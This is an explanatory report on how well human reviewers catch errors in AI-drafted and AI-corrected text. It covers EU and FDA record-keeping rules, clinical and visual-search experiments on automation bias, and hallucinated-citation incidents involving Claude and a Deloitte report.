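*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can give different answers and explanations for identical input, so each version needs several runs. For the same reason, a company that uses a fast mode that gives no reasons can't recover them by asking later, because the model would write a new explanation after the event. The paper also notes that asking for explanations can make a model less accurate, so a company should test its corrector with the same reasoning setting it uses in live work.

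*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) proposes a way to make it harder for a model to invent reasons after judging a text. The model first writes notes with cited passages. It then can't change the notes and has to score the texts from them alone. A verifier could likewise save its quotation before giving a verdict. It would then at least be unable to choose a quotation to fit a verdict it had already written down.

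### What the law requires companies to record

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system works. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers.

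Like the Act's human-oversight rules, these duties apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. A tool that summarises supply contracts would probably not be high-risk, so its owner would need another reason to keep edit records.

Article 12 doesn't require a log to contain the text before and after each edit. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification. A provider might comply with a less detailed log than the contract record above, but errors would be hard to investigate if the log omitted the edits. If a vendor holds the logs, the deployer should secure access to them in its contract with that vendor, because Article 26 covers only logs under the deployer's control.

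Six months may also be too short, because a wrong notice period can go undetected until the contract comes up for renewal. This is why the example record keeps the text until March 2028.

US rules for drug and medical device companies are more specific about changes. Under 21 CFR Part 11, which covers electronic records that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires, companies must use secure, computer-generated audit trails that record the date and time of entries that create, modify or delete a record. Changes "shall not obscure previously recorded information," and companies must keep the trail for at least as long as the record. An electronic signature must show the signer's name, the time of signing, and what the signature means, such as review or approval.

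Suppose a corrector changes a temperature in a report on a faulty batch of medicine. If the report is already a required record, replacing the old figure without preserving it would break the rule. It is less clear whether the rule covers a draft not yet entered as a record, or edits by software, because it refers to the entries and actions of an "operator". In 2003 guidance, the FDA said it would use discretion in enforcing the audit-trail requirement but would still enforce the underlying rules that require the records. A company in this field would be wise to preserve automated edits as it does human ones.

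### The cost of keeping rejected text

Edit records are cheap to store. A thousand records a day at 10 kilobytes each take up less than 4 gigabytes a year, if the company stores each source document once and refers to it by version. Generating a reason for each edit costs more. Microsoft warns that its reasoning mode takes longer and adds fees.

Privacy is a more serious problem. In Microsoft's example of the patient summary, the corrected text no longer mentions Kevin, but the edit record keeps his name beside Jane's medical details. If Kevin is another patient, the company has preserved the mix-up it meant to remove. Under the GDPR, companies may not keep personal data longer than necessary, and people can request a copy of the data held about them. That copy may have to include a false sentence that the corrector deleted.

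Legal drafts raise a similar problem because they may contain confidential advice from a lawyer. Sharing a draft with a vendor or an outside auditor could weaken the company's claim that the advice is privileged. The other side in a lawsuit may also ask for the edit records. Once a company expects a dispute, it may have to stop deleting relevant records, including embarrassing ones.

A company can reduce these risks by storing the text separately from the rest of the record. It can then restrict access to the text more tightly and delete it sooner, while keeping the versions, settings, times and decisions longer. If the tamper-evident log contains only fingerprints of the text, the company can delete the text without breaking the log. The fingerprints should use a secret key. Otherwise, someone could recover a short entry by computing fingerprints for likely names or figures and comparing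 them with those in the log.

But a fingerprint can only confirm that a copy is genuine. Once the text is deleted, an auditor can no longer tell whether "30 days" should have become "60 days". The company should therefore base the deletion date on how long it could take someone to notice an error. A few weeks may be enough for a routine answer about opening hours, but the company should keep the text of a contract summary until after the next renewal date.

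## How often reviewers catch errors in AI drafts

In the experiment that most resembles ordinary review work, doctors who edited AI-written replies to patients caught only about a third of the errors. Other experiments have had much better and much worse results, depending on who the reviewers were, the kind of error and what they could check the text against. None of these experiments used text that an automated corrector had already edited, so a company can use their methods, but its own reviewers may get different results.

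The catch rate determines how much review reduces errors. If a share $r$ of corrected outputs still contains an error, and reviewers catch a share $c$ of those, the escape rate is $r(1-c)$. When 3% of corrected outputs contain errors, reviewers who catch a third of them lower the escape rate to 2%, and reviewers who catch 90% lower it to 0.3%.

### Replies to patients

Some US health systems use language models to draft replies to patients' online portal messages, which clinicians can edit and send or replace with their own. Biro and colleagues tested this arrangement in a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises the study. Twenty primary care doctors from 13 clinics in the Baltimore-Washington area each received 18 messages with AI drafts, four of which contained errors, including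 factual mistakes and harmful omissions. The researchers then checked whether the doctors' edits had removed the errors.

On average, the doctors missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor fixed all four. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each draft, so one unusually well-hidden error can't explain the high miss rate.

In a survey, 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, 75% that they were safe to use and 70% that they were accurate. Reviewers may therefore tell a company that its AI text is good enough even when they are missing most of the errors.

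The catch rate of one third is imprecise because 20 doctors and four errors give only 80 chances to catch an error, and a different set of four errors could have produced a very different rate. Errors were also common, appearing in 22% of the drafts. Research on visual search has found that people miss more targets when targets are rare, so the same doctors might catch a smaller share of errors from a drafting model that makes fewer of them.

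If a second doctor had checked each reply independently, with the same one-in-three chance of catching an error, the two together would have caught about 56% of the errors. In practice, a second reviewer would probably add less, because a plausible error can fool both.

Evidence from working clinics is more encouraging, although it doesn't show what share of errors reviewers catch. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that clinicians in three live systems used only 12% to 36% of the drafts they received. In one of these systems, they used just 2.6% with little or no editing. A discarded draft can't mislead a patient, but clinicians also complained about tone and relevance, so they did not discard drafts only for being wrong. They may still keep a fluent draft that contains one wrong dose. In one simulation in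 the review, which used 100 invented messages from cancer patients, about 7% of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death.

### Wrong diagnoses from a language model

In a randomised trial in Pakistan, doctors had to reach a conclusion as well as edit a text. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. Forty-four doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with their usual references. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

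Doctors who received unaltered advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those who received some wrong advice. The two groups averaged 84.9% and 73.3%, respectively, on a broader score for diagnostic reasoning, which included the evidence they cited and the next steps they recommended.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because three of the six recommendations were sound in both groups. If the groups did equally well on those three cases, the whole gap came from the other three, where the share of correct first diagnoses would have fallen from 90.5% to about 62%. Using the trial's adjusted difference of 18.3 points instead of the raw one gives about 54%. On either estimate, the doctors avoided the planted error more than half the time, which is better than the result for patient messages. They had an average of 12.5 minutes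 per case and had to work out the answer themselves. Some may also have avoided the error by not consulting the recommendation.

All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. The course didn't make them immune to wrong advice, but it may have helped. The trial had no group of untrained doctors to compare them with.

The trial also had no group without AI advice, so it can't show how much worse the wrong advice was than none at all. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that, in a study of 223 healthcare professionals, wrong AI recommendations made participants significantly less accurate than they were unaided. Correct recommendations made an accurate decision ten times as likely, although that figure probably refers to odds, since someone who is already right more than 10% of the time can't become ten times as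 likely to be right. Automation bias therefore poses a dilemma, because the readiness to follow AI that leads people into errors also helps them when the AI is right.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms for signs of cancer and gave them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. In the main part of the experiment, 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong.

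| Radiologists | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made little difference when the suggestion was right. After a wrong suggestion, more experienced radiologists were much more accurate, but even the very experienced ones gave the wrong rating more often than the right one.

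Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cautions that evidence of this kind of harm comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, and doesn't establish how large or lasting the effect is. The table also compares radiologists' scores with wrong suggestions to their scores with right ones. With no suggestion, they would probably have scored in between, so part of each drop is the loss of useful help.

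Checking text also differs from grading mammograms in two ways, so these figures may not apply to it. Text should be easier to check because the reviewer can consult the source. A reviewer who doubts the notice period in a contract summary can open the contract, whereas a radiologist has to rely on judgement because no document contains the answer. But text is also harder to check in one respect, because a reviewer can approve a page of 30 claims without thinking about most of them, while a radiologist considers one suggestion at a time and has to give a rating.

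### One sentence at a time

People do much better when they know to look for errors and have only one sentence to judge. For *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026), Zhu, Zhong and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 27 volunteers, mostly students, as they judged 120 AI-written sentences about pictures. Half of the sentences contained a hallucination. The volunteers looked at a picture for six seconds, read a sentence about it one word at a time, and then said whether the sentence matched the picture.

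The volunteers judged 84% of the sentences correctly. They caught about 91% of errors in how objects related to each other, 89% of errors about which objects were present, and 86% of errors in details such as number or condition. The differences between these rates were not statistically significant. All three rates are above the overall score, so the volunteers must have done worse on the correct sentences, and they appear to have rejected about a fifth of them. In a company, false alarms at that rate would take up a great deal of reviewers' time and might lead them to spoil good text.

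The conditions were close to ideal for catching errors because the volunteers had just seen the evidence, expected half of the sentences to be wrong, and didn't need specialist knowledge. A reviewer who reads a long summary in which one claim in a hundred is false has none of these advantages.

In the brain recordings, when volunteers recognised a hallucination, their brains responded more strongly to the wrong word than to a correct one, and did so within about a fifth of a second. Zhu and colleagues did not find this early response when volunteers missed the error. This suggests that people often don't notice a missed error, rather than noticing it and deciding that it doesn't matter. If so, telling reviewers to look into anything that seems odd will not help with errors that seem normal to them. They need to check particular items, such as amounts and dates, whether or not they have doubts.

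### Clinical notes: little measurement and one good result

AI note-taking tools like Abridge's depend on clinicians to catch the software's errors. Yet *From authoring to editing* (Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg, 2026) reports that no study has measured whether trainee doctors catch them. Researchers have mostly measured time and workload. In one evaluation at five academic health centres, for example, resident physicians saved 94 minutes of record-keeping for every eight hours of scheduled work. Without data on how many errors the residents caught, nobody can tell how much of that time they saved by checking less.

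Clinicians' error reports can't show how often reviewers catch errors, because they include only the errors the clinicians noticed. In the pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 doctors used an AI tool for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them for hallucinations, omissions and other faults. To measure how many errors the doctors missed, the researchers would have needed planted errors or an independent check against recordings of the appointments.

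Human review has worked well for speech-recognition software, an earlier technology. *For the record*, a review of voice tools in healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made with the software from 63.6% to 7.8%. If these percentages are shares of notes, review removed every such error from almost nine in ten of the affected notes. The figures appear to come from a 2018 study of 217 dictated notes, in which professional transcriptionists corrected the software's text before the doctor reviewed and signed it.

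Several features of that process could explain the good result. The transcriptionists' whole job was to find errors, and they could compare the text with the recording. The doctor who checked the note next had dictated it and knew what it should contain. Speech-recognition errors are also often easy to see, because the software writes a word that sounds right but makes no sense in the sentence. Language models make fewer errors of that kind and more that read well, so a company that copied the process might not get the same result.

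Reviewers would also need enough time. According to *For the record*, clinicians in a simulation took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note. At that pace, 30 notes would take two and a quarter hours.

### Business, law and code

Studies outside medicine have also found that people miss AI errors, although few report a catch rate. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a business problem that GPT-4 tended to get wrong. Solving it required combining financial data with interview notes. Consultants who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it.

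Schwarcz and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, had law students complete realistic legal tasks. Some of the students who used o1-preview, a general-purpose model, handed in work with hallucinations. Students who used Vincent AI, a legal tool that retrieves sources, handed in about as many hallucinations as students who used no AI. The experiment doesn't show whether Vincent AI made fewer errors or made them easier to catch.

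For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI inserted bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written. They report that AI reviewers caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the code. The AI reviewers also reported bugs that didn't exist, but teams of a person and an AI reviewer did this less often. Companies therefore have a reason to use both people and AI to review AI-written code.

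### What makes a miss more likely

The experiments differ too much for anyone to rank the causes of missed errors precisely, but some patterns recur.

Expertise helps reviewers most when the AI is wrong. The radiologists are the clearest example, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* likewise reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often. A company that gives review work to its newest staff because it looks like proofreading is probably choosing the people most likely to miss errors. Expertise is not a complete solution, though, since the doctors who missed two thirds of the faulty replies were working in their own field.

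The effort needed to check a claim may matter as much as the reviewer's knowledge. The same paper reports that people defer to AI more often when its output is harder to verify. This could help explain why people did well when they had just seen the picture or could replay the recording. A company might therefore catch more errors by putting the right source passage beside each claim, which costs less than hiring more experienced reviewers.

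Time pressure makes automation bias more common, according to van Zyl (2026) in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*. But more time doesn't guarantee a proper check. The doctors in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes per case, and wrong advice still misled some of them. A reviewer can also stop early because nothing looks wrong.

Fluent writing contributes to that impression. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which fluent, professional-sounding text was more likely to mislead people. Raka and colleagues argue that writing a note forces a doctor to select and connect the facts, while reading a polished one encourages quick acceptance. They conclude that medical schools must teach reviewing as a separate skill. The argument is plausible, but none of the experiments above that measured catch rates tested reviewers on the same errors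 in both fluent and clumsy text. If fluency matters, a corrector that smooths out clumsy sentences could make review harder.

How often reviewers catch an error also depends on its kind, and omissions are a particular problem. Van Zyl divides the effects of automation bias into following wrong advice, as when a reviewer approves a wrong refund amount, and failing to act because the machine gave no prompt, as when a reviewer doesn't notice that the answer leaves out an exception. *For the record* also concludes that omissions may be especially hard to spot. They are the most common error in AI-drafted notes, according to research that Raka and colleagues cite. A reviewer, like the auditor of a corrector, should therefore read the source before the draft.

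### Two failures in practice

Real failures show how an error can get past a professional check. They don't provide a catch rate, because nobody counts the errors that reviewers removed before release.

In *Concord v. Anthropic*, music publishers sued the AI company Anthropic over its use of song lyrics. In April 2025 one of Anthropic's data scientists submitted expert testimony that cited an article in the journal *The American Statistician*. The publishers' lawyers told the court that the article did not seem to exist.

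Ivana Dukanovic, a lawyer at Latham & Watkins, which represented Anthropic, explained the error in a declaration on 15 May. The article was real. She had given the correct link to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and asked for a properly formatted legal citation. Claude returned the right journal, year and link, but the wrong title and authors. The firm's manual citation check missed these errors, along with wording errors that Claude had introduced into other citations. The court later struck out the passage of testimony that relied on the article.

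This is close to what happens when a corrector damages a good draft. The lawyers had the right source, but a step that was only supposed to tidy the text introduced the error. The citation could pass a quick check because its link led to a real and relevant article. A checker would have found the error only by comparing the article's title and authors with those in the citation. A language model can change any part of a citation when it rewrites it, even if the task is only formatting, which reviewers can easily treat as too minor to check.

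In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a Deloitte report on the system that penalises jobseekers who don't meet the conditions for their benefits. The report had cost about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist, including a book attributed to a law professor whose field he knew. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

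The department published a corrected version of the report in October, with a disclosure that Deloitte had used tools based on GPT-4o. Only 127 of the original 141 references remained. Deloitte repaid the final instalment of its fee, and the department said the report's recommendations had not changed.

Rudge was suspicious because he knew the subject, which fits the evidence on expertise. But a non-expert could also have found these errors by searching a library catalogue for the books and looking up the quotations in the published judgments. At two minutes each, checking all 141 references would have taken less than five hours.

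## How reviewers behave after a machine has already checked

Reviewers may catch a smaller share of the errors in corrected text than in raw drafts. A corrector makes errors rarer, gives reviewers a reason to relax, and can draw their attention to the passages it changed. No published trial appears to have measured how many errors people catch in text that a hallucination corrector has already edited, so the evidence is indirect and comes mostly from studies of people searching pictures.

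The closest study of corrected text is *Correcting Hallucinations in News Summaries* (2025), in which 25 computer science students rated summaries that two automatic correctors had edited. The researchers wanted to know whether automatic scores agreed with human judgement, so they collected ratings rather than counting the errors the students found. The students also saw a correct summary of each story, which a company reviewer wouldn't have.

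### Rare errors

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools in images made of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. When half of the images contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites similar results for trained radiologists and airport screeners.

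Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. People remained about as good at telling targets from harmless objects, but they wanted more evidence before reporting a target, so they missed more of them and usually raised fewer false alarms.

Psychologists describe this with a formula that separates skill from caution. If $H$ is the share of errors a reviewer catches and $F$ the share of correct claims she wrongly rejects, her skill is:

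$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

The function $z$ converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of errors and wrongly rejects 10% of correct claims, which gives a skill of about 2.1. If she becomes more reluctant to object and her false alarm rate falls to 2%, she catches only 53% of errors with the same skill. A company might take the drop in false alarms as a sign that its reviewers have improved.

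For people reviewing corrected text, the effect could be much smaller than the rise from 7% to 30%. Caruso and colleagues found that larger drops in frequency caused larger shifts in caution, and all their comparisons involved drops of at least 25 percentage points. A corrector that cuts the share of outputs with errors from 5% to 1% lowers it by only four points. The average effect may also be inflated, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which can happen when researchers publish only striking results.

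Reviewers may miss the rarest errors more often than those that are only uncommon. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, a reviewer who often sees wrong dates could miss a wrong liability limit that appears in one of every thousand summaries. Rarity alone may not explain the players' misses, since some of the rare items may have been harder to recognise.

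Some misses in these experiments happen because people respond too quickly. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people caught many of their mistakes when they could correct their last answer. Someone who has clicked "nothing there" several hundred times may click it again before realising she saw a target. A reviewer who approves short chatbot answers one after another could make the same mistake, but a lawyer who spends 20 minutes on a contract summary is less likely to.

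### Less attention behind another checker

People may also check less carefully when they know someone or something reliable has checked before them. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) tested this with 42 students who looked for cracks, scratches and soldering faults in 320 pictures of circuit boards. About half worked alone. The others received boards that a robot had supposedly inspected first, with red squares around the defects it had found.

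The robot's marks were perfect for the first 240 pictures. In the last 80, the robot marked 19 defects and missed five. Students who checked the pictures after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five defects, while students working alone found 4.2.

The students' recorded behaviour didn't reveal this. They had to move a small window over each picture with the mouse to see it clearly, so the researchers could record where they looked and for how long. Both groups searched around 90% of each picture, spent about the same time on it and reported a high level of effort. Cymek and colleagues suspect that the students who checked after the robot looked at the defects without paying full attention. If reviewers do the same, a log showing that a reviewer spent five minutes on the source document doesn't prove that she compared the two texts properly.

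The result is less certain than the reported p-value of 0.029 suggests, because that value appears to come from a one-sided test. A two-sided test on the same figures would give about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The difference could also be due to the rarity of defects rather than to trust in the robot. The students working alone had 96 defects to find, spread over the whole session, whereas those checking after the robot had only five, and none in the first 240 pictures. The distinction hardly matters to a company, because a good corrector both makes errors rare and leads reviewers to trust it.

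*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes a 1997 laboratory study by Conte and Jacobs in which people checked a document that someone else had already reviewed. They spent less time and missed more errors when the first reviewer was highly reliable, but not when the first reviewer was less reliable. This is the nearest equivalent to reading corrected business text, although the first reviewer was a person and may have left different errors than a machine would.

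Cymek's own experiment was more reassuring. People searched images for a rare letter, and some of them could see marks from a supposed partner who had made no mistakes in the first three quarters of the task. In the last quarter the partner's marks stopped, leaving nine targets unmarked. These second inspectors found 3.05 of the nine on average, almost the same as the 3.21 found by people working alone. But the marks disappeared completely, which may have made the second inspectors more careful. A corrector is more likely to fail the way the robot did, by handling most errors as usual and missing a few.

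### Errors the machine left unmarked

Spell-checkers show what can happen when software marks some errors in a text and misses others. In 2005 Dennis Galletta, a professor of information systems, and his colleagues had 65 students edit a business letter in Microsoft Word. The letter contained five errors that the software flagged, five correct passages that it flagged by mistake, and five errors that it missed, such as "role-out" for "roll-out". The software was on for 37 students and off for the other 28.

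The software helped with the errors it flagged correctly, especially for students with weaker verbal test scores. But with the software on, students with stronger scores left nearly twice as many unflagged errors in the letter as they did with it off, and caught no more of them than the weaker students. Both groups also damaged correct passages by following bad suggestions, and stronger verbal skills did not help students avoid this.

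The San Mateo Daily Journal reported error totals for the 33 undergraduates. Students with higher verbal scores averaged five errors without the software and 16 with it, while students with lower scores averaged 12.3 and 17. These totals are hard to interpret because the letter had only 15 test items, so the counts must include other mistakes or come from a different version of the test.

Radiology has a similar problem with software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Sánchez reports that readers' accuracy fell sharply when an AI system missed a cancer, although this finding comes from small or non-randomised studies.

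The spell-checker experiment matters most for companies that highlight their corrector's edits. Suppose a contract summary has three highlighted edits and a wrong renewal date in a sentence the corrector didn't change. The reviewer may check the three edits carefully and assume the rest is correct. Leaving the edits unmarked would remove the distraction, but it would also hide what was changed and make the whole text look finished.

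Unlike the students, who could find "role-out" just by reading the letter, a reviewer usually has to open a source document to discover a wrong date. This could make her rely on the machine even more. But a professional who is answerable for a contract has more reason to check than a student volunteer.

### Whether the remaining errors are harder to see

A corrector could also lower the catch rate by removing the obvious errors and leaving the subtle ones. The five errors in the blind audit by Masimov and colleagues were all subtle. Two were wrong heart-rate thresholds, and a third was a blood-pressure target that excluded 130 when the guideline's range included it. The fourth turned a recommendation to consider a treatment into a recommendation to definitely give it. The fifth widened the group of patients for whom exercise counted as low-risk.

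But most of the errors that the verifier caught were also subtle. Only six of the 59 distinct hallucinations cited part of the guideline for content it didn't contain. If the missed errors included the same proportion of these, a sample of five would have none more than half the time. The audit therefore shows that the remaining errors were subtle, but it doesn't show that correction made the average error subtler.

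A company can use its own records to check whether the errors its corrector leaves behind are harder to spot than the ones it removes. Someone who has not seen the verifier's decisions can rate how easy each error is to spot in a sample of each kind. If the ratings are similar, there is less reason to expect reviewers to catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

### Fewer errors can still mean fewer escapes

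Even if reviewers become less careful, the company may still release fewer errors, because reviewers start with fewer. The rates in this table are invented.

| | Outputs with an error before review | Catch rate | Outputs with an error after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| No corrector | 5% | 80% | 1.0% |
| Strong corrector | 1% | 60% | 0.4% |
| Weak corrector | 3.3% | 60% | 1.3% |

With the strong corrector, the escape rate falls by more than half, although reviewers catch a smaller share of the errors. If reviewers caught none, the company would still release no more errors than before, because only 1% of outputs had an error before review.

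The weak corrector removes a third of the errors, roughly the reduction that the figures from Masimov and colleagues suggested. Here the same drop in the catch rate leaves the company worse off. If $r_1$ and $c_1$ are the error rate and catch rate before the company installed the corrector, and $r_2$ is the error rate afterwards, the company breaks even at a catch rate of:

$$c^{*} = 1 - \frac{r_1(1-c_1)}{r_2}$$

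For the weak corrector this is 70%. For a corrector that halves the error rate to 2.5%, it is 60%.

The answer also depends on how many errors reviewers caught before the corrector was added, since the more they caught, the more is lost if they stop. The doctors who edited replies to patients caught only about a third of the errors. At that rate, review lowers a 5% error rate to 3.3%, so even if reviewers stopped catching anything after the weak corrector was added, the final error rate might be no higher than before.

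The strongest real-world evidence against pessimism comes from breast screening, where cancers are very rare. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez reviews, about 106,000 women had their mammograms read either by radiologists with AI support or by two radiologists in the standard way. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 5.0 per 1,000 and 73.8% for standard reading. It was no more likely to raise a false alarm, and it cut the reading workload by 44%.

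Readers may still have overlooked more of the cancers that the software missed, as the smaller studies suggest, but the trial shows that readers and software together can do better overall. This is encouraging for correctors, although a corrector changes the text and can introduce errors of its own, while a mammography system only points out suspicious areas.

A lower escape rate also doesn't guarantee less harm. If the corrector fixes wrong opening times but misses wrong doses, the number of errors will fall much faster than the harm they cause. Review also becomes less rewarding, because reviewers find errors less often. In the table, they find one error per 25 outputs without a corrector and one per 167 with the strong corrector. This may be a good reason to move some reviewers to riskier outputs, but it is also a reason to expect their attention to slip.

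### What might help reviewers

A second, independent reading has the best support. In an experiment by Cymek, people searched 320 images for a letter that appeared in a tenth of them. People working alone found 40% of the targets. Pairs who could not see each other's marks found 71% between them, slightly more than the 64% expected from two people searching alone. Knowing that someone else would also check did not make them search less carefully. However, each pair took about twice as long in total as one person and raised nearly twice as many false alarms.

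Hiding the first person's marks made little difference to how many targets the pair found. In the last quarter of the task, pairs found 70% of the targets without shared marks and 67% with them. With shared marks, the second person searched faster than the first, but the first spent slightly longer than people working alone, perhaps because someone would see the results. Having reviewers read corrected text separately is still safer, since other experiments have found that people make less effort when they follow a reliable partner. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* also reports that searching in pairs did not help people find rare targets.

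The gain would probably be smaller for text, because two reviewers may both accept the same plausible mistake. A company could give the second reviewer the source and the corrected text without the first reviewer's comments, then have the two settle any disagreements. A second review doubles the cost, so the company would have to reserve it for its riskiest outputs.

Having reviewers read the source before the edited text would cost less, but nobody seems to have tested this on corrected documents. A reviewer who already knows a contract's notice period and renewal date should depend less on what the corrector changed or highlighted. Sánchez proposes something similar for doctors, who would form their own view of a case before consulting the AI, but does not present it as a finding. A company could try the approach on half of its contract summaries and compare the errors found in each half.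 Reviewers need to write down a few key facts from the source before the summary appears, or they will be tempted to skip reading the source.

Feedback can help or harm, depending on what it leads reviewers to expect. Caruso and colleagues found that telling people after every image whether they were right made them more reluctant to report rare targets. When targets are rare, almost all such feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Showing reviewers a confirmation after each correct approval could have the same effect. Only one publication in their analysis tested feedback in batches, so it is unclear whether a weekly report would work better.

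Wolfe's team tried seven remedies, and only one improved detection. It interrupted the search for rare targets with short periods in which targets were common and people received feedback. People then stayed more willing to report a target when targets became rare again, though they also raised more false alarms. A company could start each shift with ten practice outputs, half of them containing known errors, and show reviewers what they missed before opening the live queue. It should then check whether reviewers start introducing errors into correct text.

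Mixing known targets into the ordinary workload is a different technique with a less certain benefit. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that it did not improve detection over having two people screen each image. Planted errors are still useful for measuring the share of errors reviewers catch, even if they don't increase it.

Some researchers have increased detection with false feedback, for example by telling people they had missed targets that were never there. In a mammography task, exaggerated reports of misses made people too ready to see cancer. A company that deceived its reviewers like this would risk losing their trust and filling the queue with false alarms.

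Showing reviewers real examples of the corrector's failures is a more honest way to keep them sceptical. Cymek describes an experiment by Bertović in which a colleague checked a component first and found only 66% of the flaws. Inspectors who heard that this colleague was highly experienced found as many flaws as those who heard nothing about the colleague's experience, apparently because they could see the colleague's mistakes for themselves. Reviewers who regularly see what their corrector missed may likewise give less weight to a vendor's accuracy claims.

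The case for shorter sessions is weaker. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) linked missed targets to lapses of attention among 60 people, which suggests that regular breaks could help. But the students who inspected circuit boards alone for about 90 minutes still found 85% of the five comparison defects in the last quarter, slightly above their 80% average for the whole session. In Cymek's test with hidden marks, detection did not change significantly over about an hour. Both experiments were much shorter than a full day of reading contracts, so a company should compare catch rates early and late in its own shifts before deciding how long they should be.

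## Whether explanations of edits help reviewers

The information shown beside an edit affects how many errors a reviewer catches. In experiments, people accepted fewer of a machine's wrong answers when they saw source material and more when they saw a written explanation. Most of these experiments used trivia questions or short claims rather than corrected business documents, so they are more useful for choosing which displays to try than for predicting what share of errors a company's reviewers will catch.

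### One edit, shown six ways

In the supply-contract example, the corrector changed a notice period from 30 days to 60 because it had read an old version of the contract. A reviewer could see that bad edit in any of these forms:

| Display | What the reviewer sees | Errors it can reveal | What it hides here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final text alone | "Either party may end the agreement by giving 60 days' written notice." | A statement that clashes with something she already knows | That the software changed the sentence |
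| Marked change | "30" struck out and "60" inserted | A needless edit or a lost condition | Which number is right |
| Written reason | "The contract specifies a notice period of 60 days." | A reason that contradicts itself or doesn't fit the edit | Which version the reason relies on |
| Source passage | Clause 14.2 of version 1, which gives sixty days | A misread or misquoted source | Version 2, unless the words "version 1" make her look for it |
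| Confidence score | "Support: 0.98" | An edit with weak support | That the score compares the text with the wrong version |
| Arguments on both sides | For 60 days, clause 14.2 of version 1. For 30 days, clause 14.2 of version 2 | A conflict between sources | Nothing, if the search finds both versions |

Only the last display makes this error obvious, and only because it includes version 2. The corrector's search index didn't contain that version, so a model asked to argue for 30 days would have had no evidence and might have invented some. A simpler solution is to show the passage the drafting model used beside the one the corrector used. Here the two passages came from different versions, so the reviewer would see two different notice periods.

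### Warnings and audits in a text editor

*Beyond the Chat* (Laban, Vig and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment closest to reviewing a corrector's work. It tested InkSync, a text editor in which GPT-4 suggests changes and the writer accepts or dismisses each one. The editor warns the writer when a suggestion would add new information and offers web searches for checking it. An auditor can later open a view that highlights all the remaining machine-written text, in yellow where it added information and in grey where it did not.

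The warnings depend on GPT-4 to label its own suggestions. The researchers labelled 200 suggestions by hand and agreed with GPT-4 on 97.5% of them. The agreement may be this high because noticing that a fact is new is easier than knowing whether it is true.

Thirty-five people, mostly US office workers, then tailored a travel agency's emails to customers going to Madagascar, Jordan or Malaysia. The researchers instructed the model to make subtle factual errors in some of its replies, so that about half of its suggestions were wrong. Each participant edited one email without the warnings and another with them, then spent five minutes auditing an email from the earlier tasks.

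Writers kept 23.4% of the wrong suggestions out of their emails without warnings, and 43.5% with warnings and the search tool. When an audit followed, the writers and auditors together stopped 73%. If the audited emails were typical, the auditors caught about half of the errors the writers had missed.

With warnings, the share of wrong edits accepted fell from about 77% to 57%, according to the paper's detailed results. This is a reduction of roughly a quarter, so the 44% reduction given in the introduction is an overstatement.

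Even that gain may not come entirely from the warnings. Participants seem to have edited without warnings first, so practice could have helped. Some of the improvement could also come from greater suspicion of all the model's suggestions, and the results don't show how many correct ones people dismissed. That suspicion would probably fade in a company with a good corrector, where far fewer than half of the edits are wrong.

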